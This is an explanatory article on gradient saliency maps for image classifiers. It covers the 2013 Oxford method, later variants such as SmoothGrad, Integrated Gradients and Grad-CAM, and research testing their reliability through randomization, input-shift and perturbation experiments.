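# Gradient saliency maps: the 2013 Oxford method and the evidence on its reliability

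## How the 2013 method works and how it spread

A gradient saliency map is a picture that shows which pixels of an image a classifier's output is most sensitive to. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, of the Visual Geometry Group at the University of Oxford, introduced it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) for the large neural networks that had just come to dominate image recognition. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in December 2013, and it appeared at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2014. The paper also describes a way to generate an image that typifies a class. Later researchers altered the saliency map in many ways, and the term "saliency method" now covers any procedure that scores the parts of an input by their supposed importance to a model's output. Several of the altered versions produce more attractive pictures than the original,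 but some of them later failed a basic test that the original passed.

### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and computes a score, or logit, for each class it can recognise, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". S_c(I) is the score of class c on image I. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Most of the classifiers discussed here are convolutional networks, which pass the image through a series of layers. Each layer slides small learned filters over the previous layer's output. Between layers, units called ReLUs compute max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Many networks also have pooling steps, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

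A formula called softmax turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because adding a constant to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the fraction by the same factor.

The input gradient is, for each pixel, the rate at which a class score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Backpropagation, the method already used to train networks, can compute it. In training, backpropagation starts at the output and applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer to find how the error depends on each weight. To get the input gradient, the same calculation starts from a class score and continues down to the pixels.

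### Forerunners

The Oxford group credited earlier work for both techniques in its 2013 paper. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to see what a unit deep inside a network responds to. They kept the weights fixed and adjusted the input step by step along the gradient until the unit's activation stopped rising. Their networks had learned from handwritten digits and small patches of natural images. They ran the search from nine random starting points, and it mostly ended at roughly the same pattern. This surprised them because a unit's activation isn't guaranteed to have only one peak.

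The saliency map descends from *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), in which Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed the gradient of the class probability as an explanation of a single prediction. They wanted a procedure for any classifier. If a classifier gave only a label, they fitted a smooth approximation of its decisions and differentiated that. They tried the method on iris flowers, handwritten digits and the toxicity of chemical compounds, and the explanations for toxicity agreed with what chemists knew about toxic groups of atoms. Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep convolutional networks and took the gradient of the score instead of the probability.

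The name "saliency map" was already in use in 1995, when Mørch, Kjems and colleagues published *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*. They trained small networks on PET scans of the brain and defined the saliency of a point in the scan as the change in training error from removing that point. In a task with eye movements, the largest cluster of salient points lay in the visual cortex. Their definition measures the effect of removing a point, judged over a whole training set, whereas the 2013 definition measures the effect of a tiny change to one image, and the two can give very different results.

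### The class image

The paper's "class model visualisation", here called the class image, is the answer to an optimisation problem: find the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ is a constant that sets how heavily large values count against the image. The weights of the network stay fixed. At each step one computes the input gradient and shifts the pixels in proportion to ∂S_c/∂I − 2λI, so that the score climbs while the penalty holds the pixel values down. Training runs the same procedure with the roles reversed: there the images stay fixed and the weights move.

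Simonyan and colleagues started the search from an image of zeros. Their network was trained on images with the average subtracted, so zero represented the average training image, and they added that average back to the result. The search finds only a local optimum. For several classes, the resulting pictures were recognisable and combined different aspects of the class's appearance. Because the training images were labelled, they already knew which output unit to maximise, whereas researchers who had earlier worked with unlabelled data had to identify the unit separately.

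Why maximise the score and not the probability? The derivative of softmax makes the reason plain:

∂P_c/∂I = P_c · (∂S_c/∂I − Σ_k P_k · ∂S_k/∂I)

The second term rewards any change that lowers the scores of other classes. An image's "goose" probability could therefore rise because its "ostrich" score fell, even if the image looked no more like a goose. The group also tried using the probability and found the pictures less distinct. The raw score has a weakness too, because a change that raises every class's score equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

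Later work on class images is mostly separate from work on saliency maps. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added new penalties to the optimisation to produce more recognisable images than earlier versions had. The class image describes a class as the network has learned it, while the saliency map is used to study why a particular photograph received its score.

### The saliency map

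Suppose first that the class score were a linear function of the image, S_c(I) = w_cᵀI + b_c, with the pixels written out as one long list, a weight for each and a constant b_c. The size of a pixel's weight would then tell how strongly the score responds to it. A deep network is far from linear. Close to a given photograph I₀, however, a linear function approximates it:

S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, with w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

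This is the first-order Taylor expansion, and w is the input gradient. One forward pass through the network gives the score and one backward pass gives w. A colour image has red, green and blue values at each pixel, so w has three entries per pixel. The method takes the largest absolute value of the three and plots it at the pixel's position. The result is the plain gradient map. It needs no training beyond that of the classifier and no annotation beyond the class labels. For the paper's illustrations, the group averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph.

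Taking the absolute value discards the gradient's sign. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) later found in *SmoothGrad* that this gives clearer maps on ImageNet, the large photograph collection used in most of this work. They suggested this is because a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite sign, though the ball matters equally in both. On handwritten digits, however, which are always white, the sign carries information.

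Simonyan and colleagues described the bright pixels as those that need to change least to affect the score most, and wrote that one can expect them to lie on the object. The description follows from the definition of a derivative, but the expectation about where the pixels lie is a conjecture about trained networks.

A toy score with three inputs shows what the map leaves out. Let

S = 3·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 0.5·x₃

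at the point (2, 1, 4). The ReLU is on, because 2 − 1 is positive, and the score is 3 + 2 = 5. The input gradient is (3, −3, 0.5), so the map reads (3, 3, 0.5). On the map x₃ is a sixth as bright as its neighbours, and yet it supplies 2 of the score's 5 points. If x₃ were 40 it would supply 20 points of 23, and the map would look exactly the same. Meanwhile x₂ is as bright as x₁ although it counts against the class: with x₂ at zero the score would rise to 8.

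The plain gradient map shows how quickly the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, not how much each pixel contributes to the score. Even this rate holds only near the current input. Lowering x₁ from 2 to 1 reduces the score by 3 points, as the gradient predicts, but lowering it further to 0 has no further effect because the ReLU's output is already zero.

### The localisation test

The paper contains one quantitative test of the maps. The group entered them in the object-localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge (ILSVRC-2013), where a program must name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. They had trained their network on 1.2 million images labelled with 1,000 classes, without any information about where the objects were.

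A saliency map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a head, so the group used it as a starting point for finding the whole object. They built a colour model of the object from pixels above the 95th percentile of saliency, and one of the background from pixels below the 30th. GraphCut, a standard segmentation algorithm, then used these models to divide the whole image into object and background, and the group drew a box around the largest connected region of object pixels. They repeated this for each of the network's top five class predictions.

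The method had a top-5 error of 46.4% on the test set, which is the share of images for which none of its five guesses had both the right class and a good enough box. The winner, which unlike this method was trained on object positions, had an error of 29.9%. The Oxford group's entry from the year before, an older kind of fully supervised system, had an error of 50.0% on the same dataset. The result was striking for a by-product of classification, and it showed that the bright pixels fall on or near the object often enough to be useful.

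The contest could not show whether the maps are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model computes. A good part of the result was due to GraphCut. More importantly, the contest scored how well a method located the object. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and lose points. A procedure that ignored the network and outlined the most conspicuous thing in the picture could still score well.

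### Three ways back through a ReLU

A few weeks before the Oxford paper, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) had published a different-looking method, the deconvolutional network or deconvnet, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. It starts from one active unit, sets the other units in that layer to zero and runs the network's operations in reverse, back to the pixels. It applies the filters in flipped form. At a pooling step, it sends the signal back to the position that held the largest value in the forward pass, which it has recorded. At a ReLU, it sets negative values in that signal to zero.

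Simonyan and colleagues compared these operations with backpropagation and found that the filter and pooling steps are exactly the same and only the ReLU step differs. Backpropagation passes the gradient back through a ReLU if the unit's input was positive on the forward pass, whatever the sign of the gradient. The deconvnet does not use the forward pass at the ReLU step and passes a signal back if the signal itself is positive.

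Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two conditions. They had built a network without pooling layers, so that the deconvnet had no recorded positions to work with, and its pictures of the higher layers came out blurred. Their Guided Backpropagation lets a signal through a ReLU only if the forward input and the returning signal are both positive, and it produced sharp images of the parts of a photograph that excite a unit. In formulas, which *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets side by side, with x for the forward input, R for the returning signal and 1[x > 0] equal to one if x is positive and otherwise zero:

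| Forward input x | Returning signal R | Gradient: 1[x > 0]·R | Deconvnet: max(0, R) | Guided Backpropagation: 1[x > 0]·max(0, R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| −2 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the gradient column is the derivative of something the network computes. The second row shows a drawback of the deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation, which produce cleaner pictures. If a score contains the term −2·max(0, x) and x is positive, the gradient is −2, but both of these methods return zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, pointed out that both methods can therefore miss inputs that lower the output.

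### Noise, saturation and the successors

Plain gradient maps look noisy, with bright specks scattered over the picture, many of them far from anything a person would pick out. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations. The network might really depend on those scattered pixels, or the gradient might fluctuate so sharply with small changes to the image that its value for any one version means little. They had some evidence for the second explanation. As they added noise to a photograph, the gradient at a given pixel varied widely, even though the noise was too faint for a person to see and did not change the network's answer.

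Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of n noisy copies of the image:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + noise)

The SmoothGrad researchers used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies of an image. The averaged maps look cleaner, but the researchers judged them by eye, on about 200 images, and said there was no ground truth to compare them with. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether SmoothGrad removes an artefact or smooths over something real about the network.

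The other complaint concerns saturation, where increasing a feature further no longer changes the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a minimal example, S = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The score rises from 0 to 1 as x does, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the score depends only on x. Baehrens and colleagues had already noticed in 2009 that their explanation vanishes where the class probability is flat. With two inputs, methods that remove features one at a time can also fail. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, the score reaches its maximum when x₁ + x₂ reaches 1 and stays there. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 both gradients are zero, and removing either input alone doesn't change the score.

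A modification called gradient × input multiplies each input by its gradient, xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. In a linear model, this product is each input's contribution to the score. In the toy example above, it gives (6, −3, 2), which adds up to the score of 5. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, a method that distributes the score backwards through the layers by fixed rules, reduces to gradient × input when every unit is piecewise linear, as ReLUs are. Gradient × input does not fix saturation, because any input times a zero gradient is zero. Smilkov and colleagues also observed that if black has the value 0, the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

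Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with saturation by collecting gradients along the way from a reference image x′, usually black, to the actual image x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the saturated example, with reference 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying by 2 gives x an attribution of 1, the full change in the score. The attributions always add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the reference, a property called completeness. In practice, computing the integral takes between 20 and 300 evaluations of the network. The user still has to choose the reference, and with a black one the black ball gets zero attribution, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero there.

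Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, had a different grievance. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Guided Backpropagation maps for "cat" and for "dog" were nearly identical. They left the pixels and went to the last convolutional layer, where each feature map Aᵏ is a coarse grid that records where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds the maps up and drops the negative values:

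L_c = max(0, Σ_k a_k·Aᵏ), with a_k the average of ∂S_c/∂Aᵏ over all positions

For the networks of the time, Grad-CAM produced a heat map of 14 by 14 cells, which could separate the cat from the dog but was too coarse to show stripes or ears. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the heat map to the size of the photograph and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map. Selvaraju and colleagues repeated the 2013 test of finding objects in images, this time on VGG-16, a later network from Oxford. Grad-CAM had a top-5 localisation error of 46.41%, against 51.46% for the 2013 method.

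### Adoption

In 2016, *Not Just a Black Box* listed the Oxford maps first among the "prevailing feature importance methods" and described the deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation as variants of computing gradients. The approach soon spread beyond photographs, since any differentiable network has an input gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues compared gradient-based scores with their own method on models that classify DNA sequences, Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to text and to chemistry, and Selvaraju and colleagues made maps for networks that caption images or answer questions about them. Neuroscientists use saliency maps on networks that make predictions from brain scans.

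Software made it easy to put these methods into practice. Several of the research groups released their code, and the iNNvestigate library, discussed in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), includes both plain gradients and SmoothGrad. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts gradient methods into four groups and lists the 2013 map first in the first group, under the name "Backpropagation".

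The wider family of feature attribution methods is still widely used. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe attribution scores as one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and the people who use them, and count 56 papers that introduce a method among the 105 works they survey. The plain gradient map is now used largely for comparison. Gu, Wang and colleagues (July 2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, included it among six baselines for explaining ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, and two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their own methods mask parts of the image and measure how the output changes. They acknowledge that gradient methods take little computation, but say these methods need access to the inside of the model and do not directly measure whether a region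 caused the answer.

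## Randomization tests: which saliency methods ignore the model

Nobody knows in advance which pixels a network relies on, so researchers can't check a saliency map against the right answer. Instead, they can change the network in a way they understand and see whether the map responds as it should. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) made a change that didn't affect any predictions and looked for maps that changed anyway. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps stayed the same after they destroyed what the network had learned.

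### Shifting the input

Kindermans and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with black coded as 0 and white as 1. They then built a second network for the same digits coded from −1 to 0. It has the same weights and differs only in its first-layer biases:

b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm

Here m is the shift, which is −1 at every pixel. The new bias cancels the shift, so the two networks' scores match for every digit.

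The two networks had identical plain gradient maps and identical Guided Backpropagation maps, but their gradient × input maps differed. Suppose a pixel has a weight of 2 in a linear score. In the first coding, gradient × input assigns the pixel 2 · 1 = 2 if it is white and 0 if it is black. In the second, it assigns 0 if the pixel is white and 2 · (−1) = −2 if it is black. The change in coding moves the importance from the pen stroke to the background, although both networks compute the same score for the digit.

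The Integrated Gradients maps changed when the reference image was all zeros but not when it was black. Black here means the lowest pixel value in the data, so it moves with the shift. When the group then added a checkerboard image to every digit, the checkerboard appeared in the maps with either reference. Adding the same checkerboard to the reference would restore the original map, but a user would have to know about the shift to do this.

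### Scrambling the weights and the labels

A randomization test checks whether an explanation changes when random values replace the model's weights or training labels. For the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of Inception v3, a photograph classifier trained on ImageNet. They started with the layer that produces the class scores and worked down towards the pixels in 17 steps. At each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with those of the intact network. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained. They also ran the tests on smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

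They used several measures of similarity. Rank correlation sorts the pixels of each map by value and compares the two orders, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. They computed it on both signed and absolute values. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small patches for brightness, contrast and structure. HOG similarity compares edge directions in the two maps. To check the measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and every average was within 0.002 of zero.

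The label test used networks trained on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a seven might be labelled "two". The networks reached over 95% accuracy on these training labels, which is possible only by memorising the images, and did no better than chance on new images. If a map looks the same for such a network as for one trained on the true labels, it does not explain how the images relate to their true labels.

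The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test because their maps showed no change on any network or dataset, however many layers were random. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a copy with entirely random weights. In the label test, Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence for the prediction.

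Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. In their maps of a junco, a small bird, the bird remained visible after several steps of randomization. SSIM, HOG similarity and the rank correlation of absolute values also stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The same pixels stayed bright, but their signs, which show whether they counted for or against the class, had become arbitrary.

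Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on how similarity is measured. Measured by SSIM, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

### How an untrained network can draw a convincing picture

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple routine that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. The two looked strikingly similar, especially for Guided Backpropagation and its variants. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird and knows that the network classified the image as a bird can easily assume that the outline explains why.

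To explain the resemblance, the group analysed a single-layer network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. In a uniform area they are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, the gradient changes because a different set of ReLUs is on.

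A row of six pixels is enough to show this:

0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1

Let the filter be (−1, 0, 1), which subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour, and let the positions beyond the ends count as 0. The filter's outputs are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, −1. If a ReLU has slope 0 at exactly zero, only the third and fourth are on, and near this input the score is (x₄ − x₂) + (x₅ − x₃). The gradient is therefore

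(0, −1, −1, 1, 1, 0)

The map marks the four pixels around the step from black to white, without any training.

That is the plain gradient, which passed the test on real networks. The results differ because every ReLU in the toy network adds to the score, while later layers in a real network give some units positive weights and others negative ones. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analyzed this effect in a random network with a convolutional layer followed by a fully connected one. As the number of filters grows, positive and negative contributions to the plain gradient cancel, and the map approaches random noise.

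Guided Backpropagation drops the negative signals, so this cancellation does not happen. What remains at each patch of the image is roughly an average of the filters that the patch switches on. A random filter w switches on for a patch y if it points at least partly in the same direction, and the average over many such filters points in the direction of the patch:

E[w · 1(wᵀy > 0)] ∝ y

The patches, placed in their original positions, form an approximate copy of the photograph, whichever class the map is meant to explain. Nie and colleagues therefore describe Guided Backpropagation as partial recovery of the input.

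Their experiments are consistent with this account. Guided Backpropagation on a random convolutional network produced a recognisable picture of a tabby cat, while the plain gradient gave noise. Small filters matter because recovering a small patch takes far fewer random filters than recovering a whole image. A network without local filters produced a worse picture with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional one did with 64 filters. Like the plain gradient, the deconvnet gave noise at first, but it recovered the image once the group added a pooling layer.

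Training does affect Guided Backpropagation's maps somewhat. When Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 from the bottom up and left the remaining layers random, the method removed more of the background with each trained convolutional layer. Training the final, fully connected layers made almost no difference. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the trained network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed significantly, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed. Guided Backpropagation therefore shows which parts of the image get through the trained filters, but gives little information about which class those parts support.

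Integrated Gradients and gradient × input keep the outline of the object because they multiply by the image. If a score is linear with random weights w, its plain gradient is w, which is pure noise. Integrated Gradients gives (x − x̄) ⊙ w, where x is the image, x̄ is the reference image and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result looks like a noisy copy of the photograph.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, removed the factor (x − x̄) and repeated the weight test on an Inception network. From the third randomized layer on, the maps looked random, and their SSIM with the original was almost half that of the standard version. In a language model that classifies film reviews, Integrated Gradients changed under randomization with or without the factor. That model represents each word as a long list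 of numbers with no visible outline, and the scores for these numbers largely cancel when added up into a score for the word.

### Objections to the tests

The earliest objection came before the main paper, in response to a workshop version by Adebayo and colleagues. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) reported that random and trained networks give similar explanations, both visually and by its measures. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about*, defending Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to invent. They argued that taking absolute values hides how randomization changes the attributions. If randomization turns the attributions (3, −2, 1) into (−3, 2, −1), every pixel's attribution changes sign, but the absolute values stay the same.

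*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* took up this criticism and reported both versions. On Inception v3, the signed rank correlations of Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and the plain gradient coincide, so all three pass by that measure. A reader who looks only at a map's bright areas could still mistake a random network's map for a sensible explanation. This is a good reason to show the signs, but it doesn't prove that Integrated Gradients ignores the weights.

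Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task distorts the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map that highlights the digit is reasonable for a trained network and may be reasonable for a random one too. Similar maps from the two networks therefore don't show whether the method ignores the model. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single object in the centre. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the test uses.

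They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map differs from the outline of everything in the picture. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. Its Guided Backpropagation maps for whole digits differed clearly from those of a random network. In another, they added rectangles or circles to digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In a third, they put two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. In these tasks, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the relevant object, while the maps from random networks covered both objects.

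The evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye, but it refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation never responds to training. It is compatible with the theory of Nie and colleagues, because a network trained to ignore baboons can learn convolutional filters that screen them out. A harder test keeps the network fixed and compares the maps for two classes in the same photograph. Guided Backpropagation does badly on this test, as Selvaraju and colleagues had found with a photograph of a cat and a dog.

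Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, questioned the use of the test to rank methods. Their first point concerns SSIM. For two maps A and B, it contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A procedure that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Plain gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so part of their good score may come from the noise itself.

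Randomizing a network from the top also leaves much of its activity in place. The lower layers are still trained, and the regions they respond to strongly tend to dominate the random layers that follow. Suppose two equally large groups of units have random weights, and one group is ten times as active as the other. When the stronger group raises the next unit's input, the theorem of Binder and colleagues implies that the weaker group raises it more only about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, which has them, randomizing one late layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should stay nearly the same if the output does.

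Finally, they compared the ranking of methods with that from an occlusion test. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, they took the 30 regions that a map rated highest, replaced them one after another with blurred copies and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation, which does badly in the weight test, clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients.

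Occlusion tests also have problems. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring makes images implausible and that altering them another way would give different results. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), Zimmermann and Loho removed pixels from photographs in the order each map ranked them and scored how far the class score fell, with higher numbers better. On VGG-16, Guided Backpropagation scored 2.30 with its best settings and Integrated Gradients scored 1.85. But a random ranking scored 1.59, while the true outline of the object, drawn from human annotations, scored 1.05. Since random pixels beat the object itself, a high score on this test is weak evidence that the map identifies what the network relied on.

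### What a pass and a fail mean

Failing a randomization test is informative if the randomization changed the model's output, the comparison kept the signs of the maps' values, and the task allowed the correct map to differ from the outline of the picture. Under those conditions, a map that stays the same can't show what the weights have learned. The result applies only to the network and task tested, as Yona and Greenfeld showed.

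Passing the test shows much less than failing it. Even random noise passes, and Binder and colleagues, who accept the test as a yes-or-no check, object to ranking the methods that pass by how much their maps changed. The plain gradient passes almost by definition, because its map is computed from the derivative of the score, which new weights would be expected to change. Passing shows that the plain map depends on the model, but not that the bright pixels are the ones the prediction depended on, and other studies have raised doubts about that.

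Papers from 2026 mostly treat the test as a minimum requirement. Sarpong and Commey include both versions in their checklist and note that a method can pass them and still be useless for a practical task. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied the weight test to Aurora, a weather-forecasting model. Every method's maps collapsed once randomization reached the input layers, but the paper adds that passing the test does not establish scientific validity. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten layers chosen at random instead of always starting from the top.

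Some test results still depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), randomization changed the maps built into an image classifier by two measures. The rank correlation between patches turned negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 10.9%, about what chance would give. The cosine similarity was 0.963, which would count as a fail on its own, but this measure is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares both the finished maps and the paths that signals take back through the network. After full randomization, the paths were as different as those of two unrelated random networks, but some maps, including one from the paper's own method, kept part of their structure.

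Some authors still read more into the test than it supports. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, cite the 2018 result as showing that Guided Backpropagation works as an edge detector independent of the model's parameters, although Nie and colleagues had shown experimentally that the trained convolutional layers affect its maps. Zimmermann and Loho cite the criticisms by Binder and colleagues and call the test a complementary diagnostic. They randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 and reported that the maps from one of their own methods hardly changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. But two of their other methods gave lower similarities than all competing methods, and they took this as proof of an "exceptionally strong dependence" on the learned weights. Binder and colleagues had warned against this kind of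 ranking.

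## Faults of the plain gradient map

The plain gradient map passed the shift and randomization tests, but other researchers asked whether it stays nearly the same when the image changes slightly, whether a network's predictions determine the map, and whether the bright pixels contain the information the network uses to make a prediction.

### Instability under small changes

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for pairs of images that a person cannot tell apart and that a network puts in the same class, but whose saliency maps differ greatly. They computed maps for 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs using SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. Then they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top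 1,000, whether the maps came from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues).

They also designed changes of the same maximum size to disturb the map as much as possible. One procedure dimmed the map's brightest pixels, another moved its centre of mass as far as possible, and a third drew the brightness into a chosen region. Each took 300 small steps and kept only images whose predicted label stayed the same. The first two disturbed the ranking of pixels far more than random changes did, while the network's confidence hardly changed. The third moved the bright area of the map for a photograph of a trailer truck to a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

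The 30% figure overstates the damage from random noise. The top 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of the image at the usual input size, and Ghorbani and colleagues found that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely unchanged. Someone looking only for the rough location of the bright area would often get the same answer with or without the noise, whereas the designed changes moved that area.

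The cause is the gradient's own rate of change. For a small change δ to the image,

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the score. A linear score has H = 0, so its map never changes. The simplest score that can go wrong is S = g(wᵀx), a weighted sum followed by a curve g. Relative to the gradient itself, its map changes by

wᵀδ · g″(wᵀx) / g′(wᵀx)

If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, wᵀδ is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum can be large even when each weight is tiny. With 150,000 input values and equal weights whose squares add up to one, the sum is about 387. Images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, which are much smaller, proved harder to disturb, as expected from this argument.

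In a ReLU network, the gradient stays constant until a unit switches on or off, and then it jumps. A max-pooling step over two pixels, S = max(x₁, x₂), shows this effect. At (2.01, 2) the gradient is (1, 0), and at (2, 2.01) it is (0, 1). The score is 2.01 at both points, but all of the map's brightness moves from the first pixel to the second.

Ghorbani and colleagues themselves defended the method, arguing that the map correctly gives the network's sensitivity at each of the two images and that the maps differ because the network is fragile. They are right by the definition of a derivative, but their defence limits what the map can explain. The network gives all these nearly identical images the same label, so a reason for the label should apply to all of them, but a gradient taken at one image describes the network's sensitivity only at that image.

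### Different maps for the same predictions

Two networks can make identical predictions and still have different gradient maps, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) showed in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function g(x) to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds ∇g to the gradient of each score.

A plain gradient map can highlight an input that has no influence on any prediction. For example, a model with inputs x₁ and x₂ might give two classes the scores 2x₁ and 0. The first class then has probability 1/(1 + exp(−2x₁)), and the gradient of its score is (2, 0). Adding 100x₂ to both scores doesn't change the difference between them, so the probability stays the same, but the gradient becomes (2, 100). The map now shows x₂ fifty times as bright as x₁.

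Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG19, a photograph classifier, by adding the same amount to every class score, which left the probabilities unchanged. The amount was ten times the sum of the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer. Grad-CAM then highlighted the top left corner whether the target was a football, a maze or a dog. Heat maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Further training would not undo the alteration, because the training error depends only on the probabilities.

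Nobody adds such a function to an ordinary network on purpose, but ordinary training does not rule one out either. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore had to explain why real maps look sensible at all. They proposed that a classifier contains an implicit model of its data. Suppose exp(S_c(x)), up to a constant, is the density of class c, meaning how common the image x is among images of that class. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule then gives back the softmax formula, and the input gradient points towards images that are more typical of the class:

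∇ log p(x | c) = ∇S_c(x)

On this account, maps look structured to the extent that the implicit model resembles the real distribution of images.

To test the idea, they trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term, called score matching, that pulled the implicit model towards the data, and another had a term that pushed it away. They generated images from each network by adjusting the input to raise its class scores, then had a separate network classify the images. The separate network recognised 59% of the images from the standard network, 73% from the network pulled towards the data and 16% from the one pushed away. The network pushed away from the data gave the noisiest maps. It still classified photographs more accurately than the one pulled towards the data (74.9% against 72.2%).

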